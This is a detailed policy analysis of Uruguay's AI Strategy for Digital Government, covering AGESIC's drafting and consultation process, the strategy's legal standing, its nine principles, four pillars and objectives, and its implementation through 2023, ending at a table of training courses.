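# Uruguay's 2019 AI strategy for digital government

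## How the strategy was written and adopted, 2018 to 2020

Uruguay's Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Digital Government ("the strategy") is a policy document on the Uruguayan state's use of AI. AGESIC, the country's digital government agency, drafted it in late 2018 and early 2019, opened it to public consultation in 2019 and finalised it in 2020. Its general objective is to promote and strengthen the responsible use of AI in the public administration. It has nine principles and four pillars: governance, capacity development, responsible use, and digital citizenship. The pillars contain eight objectives, each with its own lines of action. A successor, the National AI Strategy 2024–2030, covers private companies as well as the state.

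AGESIC used "AI" to mean a field of study and a set of technologies for tasks that people normally attribute to human intelligence. The examples in its *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020) include translating a document and recognising a person by their face.

### AGESIC and the Digital Government Plan

A 2005 law created AGESIC, the Agency for Electronic Government and the Information and Knowledge Society, when one in ten Uruguayan households had an internet connection (Aguirre, 2025, *Evolución y desarrollo institucional de AGESIC*). The agency is part of the Presidency of the Republic and reports directly to it, but has autonomy in technical matters. An unpaid board sets its general direction and evaluates its results. The board's five members are the executive director, a representative of the Presidency and three presidential appointees. AGESIC's budget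 also funds the units that supervise personal data protection and access to public information, though each has its own executive council. Most Latin American countries divide these functions among several institutions.

The agency's legal powers are broad but mostly limited to coordination and guidance. AGESIC's *Texto Ordenado Gobierno Electrónico* (2014), a compilation of the law on electronic government, defines the agency's purpose as improving services to citizens through information technology. Its tasks include creating the conditions for a national policy on electronic government, coordinating the government's technological strategies, setting guidelines for applying them, and proposing and coordinating projects that involve several state bodies. The board's preamble also mentions issuing technical norms and standards for state computing, which is the closest the general mandate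 comes to a power to give orders.

By 2018 the agency had more influence than this list shows. In 2015 the president had told it to put every administrative procedure of the central administration (the Presidency and the ministries) online. There were 1,630 procedures at the start. According to Aguirre, by the end of 2019 people could begin all of them online and complete 93% without going to an office. Coordinating that work with every ministry confirmed AGESIC as the lead body for digital government.

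The strategy grew out of two existing plans, the Uruguay Digital Agenda 2020 and the Digital Government Plan 2018–2020. Part of the Digital Government Plan was called *Gobierno Inteligente* (smart government). AGESIC describes smart government as basing decisions on evidence, monitoring the results of public policies more closely, and building predictive models that the state could use to design "proactive" services, which anticipate what people need. AI was the obvious technology for these models. AGESIC therefore came to AI through service delivery, and it presented the risks of AI as something to manage while improving services.

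### The drafting

Maximiliano Maneiro, deputy director of AGESIC's information technology area, said the strategy was drafted at the end of 2018 and the beginning of 2019. He was speaking at a round table on 30 June 2023, during the agency's review of the strategy. AGESIC's rapporteur, Nancy Ibarra, summarised the discussion in *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023).

The working group consisted of AGESIC's own professionals, from technology, law, sociology, medicine and other fields. Medicine was relevant because AGESIC also runs the platform for the national electronic health record. The agency presented this mixture as a way of seeing the problem from several sides. Maneiro recalls that the work began with a very technological profile, although the team was multidisciplinary.

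The group first surveyed what other governments had done. It distinguished countries with national strategies for developing AI, such as the United States, Finland and France, from Canada and Italy, which it regarded as pioneers of AI strategies centred on digital government. It studied Canadian and Italian documents and working processes and consulted the experts directly involved.

Uruguay also had an international commitment to build on. In 2018 it joined a forum of digitally advanced governments, then called the Digital 9 or D9 and now Digital Nations. The same year the members agreed on five objectives for their own use of AI, which AGESIC reproduced in the strategy. In the English version, *AI Strategy for the Digital Government*, they amount to the following:

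1. Understand and measure the impact of AI, and develop and share tools for doing so.
2. Be transparent about how and when government uses AI, and begin from a user need and a public benefit.
3. Explain AI decisions in a meaningful way, and let people review the results and challenge them.
4. Share source code, training data and other relevant information as openly as possible, while protecting personal information, system integration, and national security and defence.
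5. Train the government employees who develop and use AI.

In 2019 the D9 added a working group to exchange frameworks for responsible use and methods for analysing the impact of algorithms. Much of the list reappears in Uruguay's strategy, where AGESIC called for publishing algorithms and training data, disclosing the processes that use AI, and training officials. The strategy's nine principles do not include the opportunity to challenge a decision.

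AGESIC kept collecting views from abroad while it wrote the strategy. Its *Acta 03/19* (2019), the minutes of a board meeting on 30 January, records an invitation to a workshop on national AI policy in Latin America. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Centro Latam Digital were to hold it in Mexico City on 25 and 26 February. The three board members present approved AGESIC's participation. The draft principles were public five weeks after the workshop.

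### Why the scope stopped at the public sector

A national AI policy, the theme of that workshop, would normally cover industry, research and education as well as government. Javier Barreiro, a former director of information technology at AGESIC and a promoter of the strategy, told the 2023 round table that the agency had considered a wider scope but kept to digital government because its powers were limited and a broader strategy would have been complex. By 2023 Barreiro favoured a broader strategy, but warned that it would require re-examining AGESIC's institutional position, powers and functions.

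This account is one participant's memory, given more than four years later and summarized by a rapporteur. The legal texts are reasonably consistent with it. AGESIC's mission includes promoting the best use of information technology by people, companies and government, but its coordination tasks chiefly concern state bodies, and nothing in the 2014 compilation put it in charge of industrial or research policy.

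Other parts of the state were already working on the economic side. In 2019 the Ministry of Industry, Energy and Mining and the secretariat of Transforma Uruguay, the government's competitiveness programme, coordinated a Roadmap on Data Science and Machine Learning for strategic sectors. According to *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*, the public education administration, the University of the Republic, the research and innovation agency and several other institutions took part. When people later asked AGESIC about employment or particular sectors, it referred them to documents by these offices.

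AGESIC received the wider mandate through Article 74 of Law 20.212, of 6 November 2023, which required it to design a national AI strategy for both the public and private spheres. The agency had already begun its review and was discussing a broader scope, but the law gave it the authority to adopt one.

### Two consultations and a long silence

AGESIC consulted the public twice. On 1 April 2019 it posted the nine draft principles as *Principios Generales sobre el uso de inteligencia artificial para el gobierno digital* (2019). On 14 May its open government team, the Equipo de Gobierno Abierto, published *Propuesta de la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2019), the full draft, which included the principles. The consultations overlapped in practice, as Microsoft Uruguay and the technological university UTEC submitted their papers on the principles on 23 May, nine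 days after the full draft went online.

Few people commented on the principles or the full proposal. The principles received nine comments from seven contributors. DATA Uruguay, a civil society organisation, sent two, Microsoft Uruguay and UTEC sent one each, and four individuals sent the other five. The full proposal received ten comments from about five contributors. DATA Uruguay wrote five of them, and two other comments pointed out places where the text was cut off. Two individuals sent one comment each, and the communications regulator, URSEC, sent the last one on 25 June.

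The draft received nineteen comments from roughly ten contributors, and DATA Uruguay wrote seven of the comments. UTEC and URSEC were the only public institutions to comment in their own names. No ministry did, although the draft included a target to train every body in the central administration. AGESIC had written that the success of AI in the public administration depended on work with citizens and interested groups. Since its own staff had drafted the strategy, others contributed mainly by commenting online, and the outside influence on the final text came largely from one organisation. By contrast, more than 300 people contributed to the national strategy that followed.

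In 2019 most contributors received a standard message of thanks and were told that the working group would analyse the comments and prepare a new version. The exchange then stopped for over a year. In March 2020 a new government took office after the same political force had governed for three consecutive terms. José Clastornik, the only executive director AGESIC had ever had, left the post. Hebert Paguas took over in June while also serving as director general of the Presidency. COVID-19 arrived at the same time, and according to Aguirre, the agency spent the next two years largely on the demands of the pandemic, including a contact-alert app and remote working for civil servants.

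AGESIC posted all of its substantive replies within about half an hour on the afternoon of 10 September 2020, fourteen to seventeen months after the comments they answered. The change of government and the pandemic cannot explain the whole delay, because eight months had already passed between URSEC's contribution and March 2020.

AGESIC reported changes to the text in several replies. In others it deferred the point to the governance model (the roles, rules and decision procedures for public-sector AI), which it still had to define. When DATA Uruguay asked for deadlines and assigned responsibilities, the Equipo de Gobierno Abierto answered that action plans would deal with these, and that it was still defining them with "las nuevas autoridades" (the new authorities). The papers from UTEC and URSEC have no substantive reply under them.

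### 2019 or 2020, and with what legal force

The strategy is dated to either 2019 or 2020, depending on which stage is counted. The drafting and the consultations point to 2019, so Aguirre places the strategy among AGESIC's work of 2015 to 2019. The Uruguayan government now uses 2020, and the later national strategy lists the "aprobación" (approval) of the earlier one under that year.

The strategy exists in two Spanish versions. One, *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital*, is undated and lacks the amendments that AGESIC announced to commenters. The other has "Versión 0.2" and "2020" on its cover and includes them. For example, the undated text requires the governance model to cover "actors", and version 0.2 adds that these may be public, private, academic or from civil society. AGESIC's replies of 10 September refer to the amended passages by objective and page, so the revision must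 have existed by then. The English translation follows the older wording and therefore lacks the changes that came out of the consultation.

The cover of version 0.2 still describes it as a proposal for public consultation, which would be odd for an approved document. AGESIC nevertheless called the revised text the "documento final" in its replies.

No known legal act adopted the strategy. The government says it was approved in 2020 but cites no decree, law or resolution and does not name the body that approved it. Aguirre, who cites a statute or decree for most steps in AGESIC's institutional history, cites only the strategy itself. AGESIC's board may have approved the strategy in a resolution that neither source cites, since it approved the 2014 compilation by resolution.

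Uruguay has adopted other digital policies more formally. In September 2009 an executive decree approved a set of "Principles and Strategic Lines for Networked Government" and made AGESIC responsible for monitoring, evaluating and policing compliance. Another 2009 decree required the Presidency and all ministries to adopt an information security policy. A similar decree for AI would have given AGESIC a clear basis for demanding that ministries follow the AI strategy's principles.

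Without one, the strategy was most likely a statement of policy, which committed AGESIC to a programme of work but did not by itself bind other public bodies. A ministry that ignored the principles when deploying an AI system would not have broken the law for that reason alone, but it would still have been subject to the 2008 statutes on personal data and on access to public information. AGESIC made the same distinction in September 2020, when a commenter asked it to list the relevant legislation. It replied that existing rules had to be followed whether or not the document included them.

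## The nine principles and what each requires

Five of the strategy's nine principles concern the purpose of AI, the general interest, human rights, added value and ethics. The other four are transparency, responsibility, security and privacy by design. Most are only a sentence or two long. The strategy probably did not bind other public bodies, so the principles' effect depends largely on whether an outsider could tell if a ministry was following them.

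Only two of the nine principles, transparency and responsibility, clearly set specific requirements of their own. Transparency requires a public body to publish the algorithms, training data and tests of its AI systems and to disclose every process that uses AI. Responsibility requires each system to have an identifiable party who answers for it. The privacy and security principles refer to existing law, and the other five mostly state aims.

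AGESIC barely changed the principles after the first consultation. Apart from grammar and capitalization, the April 2019 and 2020 texts differ in two phrases, one under transparency and one under responsibility. The agency explained neither change in its replies to commenters.

### Purpose, general interest, human rights and added value

Under the purpose principle, AI should strengthen human abilities, complement them wherever possible and improve people's quality of life. To follow it, a ministry would presumably favour tools that help its staff over tools that replace them. But "wherever possible" is so broad that it is hard to think of a project that would clearly break it.

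The general interest principle requires state AI to promote inclusion and equity, and public bodies to work specifically to reduce unwanted bias in data and models. A body that trained a model on its past benefit decisions, for instance, would have to check whether those decisions had disadvantaged particular groups. AGESIC did not prescribe a test for bias or a level of bias at which a body should abandon a system, so a ministry that had worked to reduce bias could not show that it had done enough.

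The human rights principle, a single sentence, requires any AI solution to respect human rights, individual freedoms and diversity. Elsewhere in the strategy, AGESIC tied this to the standards in international human rights instruments, which also limit what the state may do. Uruguay already had to respect those standards, and the principle adds no procedure, such as a rights assessment before a system goes into use.

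Added value means that a public body should use AI only where it improves a process, which at least gives officials a reason to turn a project down. In April 2019 one commenter proposed comparing results after a body introduced AI with how it had worked before, which would have made it possible to check whether a project met the principle. AGESIC replied that the future governance model would address the suggestion. That model was also meant to include criteria for accepting and ranking projects, such as purpose, general interest and value to the process. It could have made the aims conditions for approval, which the principles themselves do not do.

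### Transparency

A public body must make available the algorithms and data used to train and run an AI system, along with its tests and validations. It must also disclose all processes that use AI without waiting for a request, which is known as active transparency. This applies to AI that supports decisions as well as AI that delivers services, so a ministry would have to disclose a model that only advises an official.

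In April 2019 the principle required transparency in compliance with "current law on access to public information". The 2020 text has only "current law". This also covers laws that restrict publication, such as those on personal data and intellectual property, so it is a somewhat weaker basis for demanding disclosure. The edit did not remove any legal rights, because the access law (Law 18.381) applies regardless. AGESIC's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024), guidance for public bodies based partly on the strategy, says that information about the algorithms they use is in principle public and that anyone can request it. A body that cannot explain how a system works must give the reasons. The law has exceptions, which bodies must consider case by case, and a confidentiality clause in a supplier's contract may justify one.

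DATA Uruguay agreed with the principle but wanted it to specify open-source code for algorithms and open training data. Otherwise, it warned, bodies might offer "explanations" that were not enough to understand how an algorithm worked.

DATA Uruguay wanted open code to be a requirement for every system. AGESIC left the principle unchanged and answered that it had included the suggestion in Objective VI, on the transparency of algorithms. That objective provides for standards on publicising how bodies develop and train their systems, "promoviendo el uso de código y datos abiertos" (promoting the use of open code and data), so AGESIC would encourage open code rather than require it. Another commenter asked for the code to be open to citizens on a Git-type platform, and AGESIC left this to the governance model.

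The duty to publish training data raises a separate problem with personal data. One person wanted data from sensors and other sources to go straight to the public in an open format, so that nobody could interfere with it. AGESIC shared the intention but pointed out that a body would first have to anonymise any personal data. This limit is sensible, but it has to come from the words "current law" because the duty to publish contains no exception of its own.

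By 2024 AGESIC was reading the transparency duty much more loosely. Under its recommendations, for example, a body whose system uses personal data and proprietary code does not necessarily have to publish either one, and a general explanation of their characteristics can be enough. This is close to what DATA Uruguay had warned about five years earlier.

### How much opacity the state may accept

A later passage, in the pillar on responsible use, is in some tension with the transparency principle. AGESIC wrote that AI can produce unexpected results that are difficult to explain, so the public administration would have to decide how much opacity it was willing to deal with, and in which contexts, to benefit from the technology. The passage covers open-source systems "o incluso propietarias" (or even proprietary ones), within current law.

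Whether this contradicts the principle depends on the kind of opacity. Temesio Vizoso (2022) distinguishes openness from interpretability in *Reflexiones sobre la inteligencia artificial y la bibliotecología*. Openness applies to AI as to any other software, while interpretability means understanding how a system processes its inputs and which factors matter most. A ministry could publish everything about a neural network and still be unable to explain why the network rejected a particular application.

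That lack of interpretability is compatible with the transparency principle, which requires publication but not explanation. It is harder to reconcile with Objective VI, which called for AGESIC to set standards so that people could interpret and explain decision-making algorithms "en todo momento" (at all times). The successor *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030* made explanation part of a principle, "transparency and explainability".

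Proprietary code is a more serious problem because a public body cannot publish an algorithm that its supplier keeps secret, and the principle makes no allowance for this. When DATA Uruguay raised the point in May 2019, it found the passage unclear. The passage also seemed to conflict with the rest of the document and with Uruguay's Free Software Law, which allows the state to use proprietary software only by exception. Perhaps AGESIC meant that even proprietary systems had to give access to their code. If it was allowing exceptions, DATA Uruguay thought they would undo everything the strategy had established earlier.

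AGESIC did not say which reading was right. In its reply on the Equipo de Gobierno Abierto consultation page, it promised to promote open-source code in line with the Free Software Law and to assess any exceptions under existing rules and the governance model's mechanisms.

The objection is weaker on the Free Software Law than on the transparency principle. The 2020 passage is expressly subject to current law, and DATA Uruguay itself accepted that the law allows exceptions. But the conflict with the transparency principle remains, because a ministry allowed to use proprietary software may still have no right to publish the software's code. The ministry would have to negotiate that right with the supplier, and the principle does not require this.

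Even full openness might not let outsiders reproduce a system. Temesio Vizoso points out that training needs large amounts of data, technical resources, staff and time, and therefore recommends releasing the trained models too. AGESIC's list of things to publish did not expressly include trained models.

### Responsibility and ethics

Every AI solution must have a clearly identifiable party responsible for it. The April 2019 wording made that party responsible for the "actions" arising from the system's operation. The 2020 wording replaced "actions" with "consequences", which is clearer and probably broader. If a system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the action is the refusal, and the consequences include the money the person doesn't receive.

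One commenter asked whether this party would be the developer, the algorithm or the company that hired the developer. AGESIC considered the question too detailed for a general strategy and said it would address it when implementing the objectives.

The strategy could have placed responsibility on the public body that chose to use an AI system in a single sentence. Uruguay's data protection law already has a similar one, which defines the party responsible for a database or for data processing as whoever owns the database or decides on the purpose, content and use of the processing. As written, the principle arguably lets a ministry comply by naming its supplier. The ministry also does not have to publish the name, so compliance is easy to check from inside the state but harder from outside.

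The ethics principle requires people, rather than the AI system, to resolve any ethical dilemma that arises in developing or applying AI. It does not define what counts as a dilemma or specify who should decide.

DATA Uruguay asked whether the decision would go to superiors within the body concerned, to AGESIC, or to a statewide ethics committee. Another commenter thought a committee was necessary and wanted it to include government, civil society, users and companies, who would also act as observers and help set priorities. AGESIC told both that it would consider their proposals when designing the governance model. Until that model existed, a ministry could satisfy the principle by letting its own project team decide, even if the team had an interest in going ahead.

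### Privacy and security as imported law

Public bodies must build privacy and information security into AI systems from the design stage. AGESIC relied on rules already in force for the details, declaring that the strategy includes Uruguay's data protection principles and the cybersecurity rules that apply to AI.

The main source is Asamblea General de Uruguay's *Ley Nº 18.331 Protección de Datos Personales y Acción de "Habeas Data"* (2008), which covers the public and private sectors. It has seven principles: legality, accuracy, purpose, prior informed consent, security, confidentiality and responsibility. Purpose is likely to matter most for AI. A body may not use personal data for purposes incompatible with the original reason for collecting them, so it cannot assume that it may train a model on old administrative records. Consent is less of an obstacle because the state does not need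 it for data it collects in carrying out its functions. The law excludes databases for public security, defence and criminal investigation, so much AI in policing may fall outside it.

Privacy by design has its own legal rules. The *Guía de Protección de Datos Personales para empresas* (2024), published by the data protection regulator (URCDP), cites a February 2020 decree that gives examples such as pseudonymising data and collecting as little as possible. The guide is for companies, but the data protection law also binds public bodies. An impact assessment is compulsory in certain cases, including when an organisation processes biometric data or data on more than 35,000 people, a number that many national registers would exceed.

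Article 10 of the data protection law requires measures against loss, alteration and unauthorised access, and prohibits storing personal data in databases that lack technical safeguards. The strategy's security principle also covers general cybersecurity rules, whether or not a system holds personal data. AGESIC did not list those rules, so each ministry had to find out which ones applied.

### Automated decisions and the 2022 amendment

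Article 16 of Law 18.331 is the provision most directly relevant to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects and significantly affects them, if the decision rests on data processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, such as work performance, credit, reliability and conduct. The article, as the Asamblea General de Uruguay passed it in 2008, covers processing "automatizado o no" (automated or not), so the right does not depend on the use of AI.

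A person can challenge an administrative act or private decision that judges their behaviour if its only basis is processing that defines their characteristics or personality. They can then find out which criteria and program the responsible party used. The strategy's nine principles do not include a right to challenge decisions, and this right partly fills that gap. The "only basis" condition is a major limit, because a ministry could argue that the right does not apply if an official considered evidence besides the system's score. The transparency principle, by contrast, covers systems that merely support a decision.

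AGESIC incorporated the data protection law's "principles" into the strategy, which technically leaves out article 16 because that article is in the law's chapter on rights. This makes little practical difference, since the article applies to public bodies anyway.

Parliament strengthened these protections in Law 20.075, a budget law enacted in October 2022. When the regulator announced the planned reform that August, it said the aim was to make data processing more transparent, especially where algorithms make decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Uruguay*, a legal news item. The law firm Andersen's *Modificaciones a la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* describes two changes, in force since 1 January 2023:

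- Organisations must tell people in advance about the evaluation criteria, procedures and technical solutions they use when automated processing may lead to a decision that significantly affects them. Previously, people could obtain this information only after challenging a decision.
- The data protection regulator may set the criteria and procedures that organisations must follow in the automated processing of personal data.

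The regulator gained a power over AI that the strategy had not given AGESIC. This power does not cover systems that use no personal data, such as a model that predicts when a road will need repair.

### Comparison with other Latin American strategies

*Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021) compares Uruguay's strategy with strategies and drafts from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. It looks for ethics and human rights in each country's objectives, principles, actions, and vision or goals.

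A comparison of six countries' AI strategies lists ethics as a guiding principle only for Uruguay and Colombia, but Uruguay is the only one of the six for which it lists no specific actions on ethics. It lists human rights among Uruguay's principles, but not among its objectives, actions or goals. Argentina, by comparison, planned an AI ethics committee, and Brazil's strategy provided for reports on the impact of AI on human rights.

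The two researchers acknowledge that their classification involves a good deal of judgement. They counted ethics among Uruguay's objectives because AGESIC promised to promote compliance with agreed ethical values, but that promise is a line of action under Objective II and could equally have counted as an action. The strategy also provides for guidance on analysing the impact of algorithms, which could help protect rights even though it does not mention them. Still, their result fits the consultation record, in which AGESIC accepted ethics as a principle but put off deciding who would apply it.

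## The four pillars, eight objectives and their lines of action

The strategy's four pillars together contain eight objectives and eighteen lines of action. The first pillar includes a governance model that AGESIC still had to write, and to which it left many questions about the principles. Most of the lines of action describe something to produce, such as a map, a training programme or a set of guides.

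### Governance: Objectives I and II

Objective I is to identify Uruguay's AI "ecosystem", the people and organisations that work on AI or have a stake in it. AGESIC planned a map of public bodies, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations, showing each one's role, experience and area of work. It also wanted a forum on the state's use of AI to define guidelines, oversee training and encourage research.

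Objective II covers the governance model and a framework for putting it into practice. Together they would set out who takes part, their roles and responsibilities, the rules, the procedures for making decisions, performance indicators and guidelines for analysing impact. A separate line of action is to promote active transparency and compliance with the agreed principles. It is the only one of the eighteen lines of action about compliance with the principles in general, and it goes no further than promoting it. In the English translation, *AI Strategy for the Digital Government*, this line calls for active transparency "in compliance with" ethical principles, which makes transparency seem like the whole task.

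Much of the pillar's practical content is in its introduction and does not reappear in the lines of action. There AGESIC wrote that governance should include:

- a method for selecting and ranking AI projects, which would also consider the need behind each project
- a maturity model, which would combine technical, organisational and human factors into one indicator of the public administration's progress with AI
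- a model for good-quality data, based on an open data standard
- an AI observatory, to supply information for decisions
- a monitor of running projects, to identify their effects and act on them
- a process for recording lessons learned.

The selection method would apply before a project began and the monitor while it ran, so together they could have covered most of a system's life. But AGESIC wrote only that a monitor "será conveniente" (would be advisable), while it wrote that governance "deberá" (must) provide for the observatory.

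### Capacity development: Objectives III and IV

AGESIC described training as the starting point for adopting AI in the state. Officials needed to understand the technology's benefits and risks, recognise where it was useful, and know how to introduce and monitor it. The agency also expected public bodies to need new kinds of staff, including people with a background in the humanities, to improve how AI systems and their users interact.

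Objective III has three lines of action: develop a training programme for the various disciplines and jobs involved, train 100% of the bodies in the central administration, and encourage an organisational culture that favours AI, including through change management. Under Objective IV, which covers learning from experience, AGESIC would promote exchanges between the public and private sectors, in Uruguay and abroad, and create a "knowledge space" where public bodies could share good practice.

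The 100% target applies to government bodies rather than individual officials, so a ministry might qualify after sending only a handful of people on a short course, depending on the programme. The target also leaves out much of the state. In June 2023, during AGESIC's review of the strategy, Verónica Salaberry of the state insurance bank, BSE, asked for the strategy to extend beyond the central administration to autonomous bodies, decentralised services and departmental governments.

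### Responsible use: Objectives V, VI and VII

The third pillar has the most technical content. AGESIC called it "use and application of AI" in its list of pillars and "responsible use" in the pillar's heading. AGESIC argued that moving from pilots to large-scale systems takes careful planning, above all of data, which public bodies should treat as a critical asset.

Objective V has two lines of action. The first is to produce guides that would help officials choose suitable problems for AI, then design and introduce a system. These would cover the use of cloud services, the choice of tools and data protection. The second is to improve the integration, management and availability of good data, including privately held data of public interest.

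Under Objective VI, AGESIC would set standards for analysing the impact of decision-making algorithms and for monitoring, auditing and explaining them. It would also set procedures for publicising how public bodies develop, train and launch AI systems, and the results. AGESIC did not specify whether "decision-making algorithms" included systems that only advise an official, though the transparency principle expressly covers those systems.

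Objective VII provides for action plans, proofs of concept and pilots in "defined strategic sectors". The strategy does not name the sectors or assign anyone to choose them.

### Digital citizenship: Objective VIII

The last pillar has a single objective, public awareness and trust. AGESIC thought that science fiction's apocalyptic futures had made people afraid of AI. It also argued that people needed to know enough about AI to protect their rights, because some countries were already using it in education, justice and health.

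The lines of action are campaigns to explain what AI is and how the public administration uses it, better ways for people to learn about and exercise their digital rights, and the development of "digital intelligence". AGESIC divided digital intelligence into digital citizenship, digital creativity and digital initiative, and hoped it would help people take part in developing AI systems.

Trust is a poor measure of whether the awareness campaigns worked, because an honest campaign about a badly designed system should make people trust it less.

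### How the parts depend on each other

The principles depend most on Objective II. A public body can name someone responsible for a system on its own, but only a governance model could determine what that person must do, who settles an ethical dilemma, or whether a project adds enough value to go ahead. Objective VI would provide the standard that auditors need to check a system, and the account of how the body tested it that citizens need when they read a published algorithm.

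The impact analysis and audits under Objective VI require trained staff (Objective III), decent data (Objective V) and an auditor. In its introduction to the strategy, AGESIC called for audits by "impartial third parties", but none of the eighteen lines of action creates or appoints such an auditor. The campaigns under Objective VIII could tell people how the state used AI only if someone had collected that information, which was a natural job for the observatory.

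Uruguay's earlier experience with predictive policing, described by the OECD (2022), shows why this mattered. At the end of 2013 the government bought PredPol, software that predicts where crimes are likely to happen, reportedly from the type, place, date and time of past crimes. The model's design was not public, and there were concerns that past bias in the criminal justice system would count against marginalised groups. In 2017 the Ministry of the Interior ran a comparison in Montevideo, where half the police stations used PredPol and half used ordinary statistical reports by the police's own analysts. It found no significant difference between the two sets of predictions, and PredPol was dropped.

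Several parts of the later strategy would have applied to the ministry's purchase of PredPol. A selection method might have required the ministry to show, before the purchase or soon afterwards, that PredPol was better than the existing reports. The standards of Objective VI could have covered the bias and the secrecy. But the method and the standards could have been applied only if the governance model gave someone the authority to impose them on a ministry.

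AGESIC did not put the objectives in any order of priority, so training and pilots could go ahead while the governance model waited.

### What the consultation changed

The 2020 text makes five changes of substance to the objectives in the older *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital*.

| Objective | Older wording | 2020 wording |
|---|---|---|
| II: governance model | Covers "actors" | Gives examples: public, private, academic, civil society |
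| III: training programme | Covers the relevant disciplines and jobs | Adds that academia and local industry will help deliver it |
| V: technical guides | Cover cloud services, tools, data protection, "etc." | Replace "etc." with the role of people who take part in the results |
| VI: decision-making algorithms | Standards for interpretability and explainability | Standards so that people can interpret and explain them "at all times" |
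| VI: publicising how bodies develop AI | Covers processes and results | Adds the promotion of open code and open data |

DATA Uruguay prompted at least four of the five changes, though AGESIC usually adopted less than DATA Uruguay had asked for. The comments in Gobierno Abierto's *Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2019) show that, on Objective II, DATA Uruguay asked which sectors would take part, whether foreign actors could join, and what form governance might take, such as a committee or management by a single body. AGESIC replied that it had incorporated the contribution, but it added only the list of sectors.

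The change to Objective V kept little of the comment that prompted it. DATA Uruguay had pointed out that people often do part of the work inside supposedly automatic systems. They may improve the training or resolve unusual cases, and some products sold as AI are really people doing the work. If those people see sensitive data, a public body has to take additional precautions. The 2020 text reduced this to "el rol de quienes participan en los resultados" (the role of those who take part in the results), which an official who had not read the comment would struggle to understand.

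On training, by contrast, AGESIC went further than DATA Uruguay's request to involve academia in designing and delivering the programme, and also added local industry.

### Missing targets, deadlines and responsible bodies

The training target is the only number in the eight objectives. No objective has a deadline, a budget or a named body in charge.

In May 2019, DATA Uruguay suggested making at least some of the objectives more specific, ideally "S.M.A.R.T." (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), for example by adding time frames or responsibilities. AGESIC added no dates to the strategy in response. Its reply, in September 2020, left these points to action plans that it had yet to settle with the new authorities. Less than a minute later, it told another commenter, who wanted a nationwide debate on AI that reached schools and remote areas, that the action plans already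 covered the idea. AGESIC may have been using "action plans" loosely to mean the lines of action.

Other Latin American governments had similar gaps, though few had as many. The OECD compared six strategies and judged Uruguay's goals only partly measurable, which left some actions open to interpretation. This seems fair, perhaps even lenient, given that Uruguay's strategy contains a single number. Brazil's goals were mostly unmeasurable too, apart from a promise to introduce AI in at least twelve public services by 2022. Neither Brazil nor Peru generally set time frames. Chile and Colombia named someone responsible for each action. Only Colombia had clear funding and a monitoring instrument.

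Without end points, progress is hard to judge from outside. *En busca de rumbo* (Scrollini, Cervantes and Mariscal, November 2021), a review of AI policy in Latin America, reported AGESIC's own estimate that it had completed 70% of the strategy and was working on good-practice guides. The review did not show how the figure was calculated. It could mean that AGESIC had finished about thirteen of the eighteen lines of action, or that it had made some progress on nearly all of them. It is also unclear whether the estimate included the observatory, the maturity model and the other promises in the introduction to the governance pillar.

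Participants made the same complaint when AGESIC reviewed the strategy. *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* summarises a session on 28 June 2023 at which Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay said that the objectives were broad and should be quantifiable, so that people could monitor progress, and that every measure needed a responsible actor. Adrián Rosso of INEFOP, the national employment and training institute, found the document rather descriptive and general. Rosso wanted specific goals, named sectors, responsible parties and concrete actions, and thought these would also clarify the risks and impacts. A week later, a working group on governance proposed, among other things, a plan with deadlines, a budget and responsible parties.

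Valeria Colombo, a member of AGESIC's own staff, also said that the text took the benefits of AI for granted but presented the risks only as potential. Colombo wanted the objectives themselves to include safeguards for human rights and ways of minimising harm, and found the document's structure hard to follow.

The criticism is a little unfair to the introduction, where AGESIC wrote that AI "implica riesgos y amenazas" (involves risks and threats). It fits the objectives better, because most of them are about expanding the use of AI or preparing people for it. The main exception is Objective VI, whose impact analysis and audits could reveal harm, but none of the objectives limits what the state may do with AI.

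### The case for a general text

There are reasonable arguments for a first strategy without much detail. Gonzalo Arzúa of the social security institute, BPS, told the same session that the first version had been a phase of "evangelización", or spreading the word about AI, and that the second should build real capacity. He also warned against making the strategy too rigid, because public bodies needed room to take up new opportunities. That concern was sensible in 2019, when few public bodies had any experience with AI.

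AGESIC's legal role was mostly to coordinate and advise, so it would have had trouble holding a ministry to a deadline that the ministry had not accepted.

Detail did not guarantee that a strategy would outlast a change of government. Argentina's 2019 plan had measurable goals and a responsible party for each of its main areas, but Scrollini and colleagues found no evidence in 2021 that anyone was carrying it out after the government changed. Uruguay's more general strategy remained in place after its own change of government in 2020. Two countries are too few to show whether detail matters, and Argentina's new government may have dropped the plan for unrelated reasons.

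These arguments explain why ministries had no deadlines better than they explain why AGESIC had none. The agency could have set dates for the ecosystem map, the technical guides and the governance model without binding anyone else. It later accepted a time frame for one of the strategy's promises, the observatory. According to the OECD's policy database entry *Observatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Estado*, AGESIC and the access to information unit, UAIP, took on its creation as Commitment 1.6 of the open government plan for 2021–2024.

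## What was carried out by the end of 2023

AGESIC made the most progress on training, pilot projects and a network of officials interested in AI. The governance model was still pending in mid-2023, almost three years after the agency finalised the strategy, and AGESIC did not launch the AI Observatory until 2024.

Much of the work went through fAIr LAC Uruguay, a joint initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank Group and AGESIC to promote responsible AI by putting the strategy into practice. fAIr LAC presents all four pillars as its framework but describes only two areas of work, one combining training with digital citizenship and the other consisting of pilots. Neither covers governance, the pillar on which the principles most depended. AGESIC may have worked on governance separately from fAIr LAC, its main partnership for carrying out the strategy.

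### Training

By about August 2021 the initiative offered five courses, each for a particular group of public employees.

| Course | Audience | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | Senior and middle managers | Self-paced |
| AI: promises, realities and challenges | Public officials in general | Self-paced |
| Ethical and legal challenges of AI | Lawyers and other legal staff | In person and live online |
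| AI in practice | IT staff | In person and live online |
| Deep learning | IT staff | Live |

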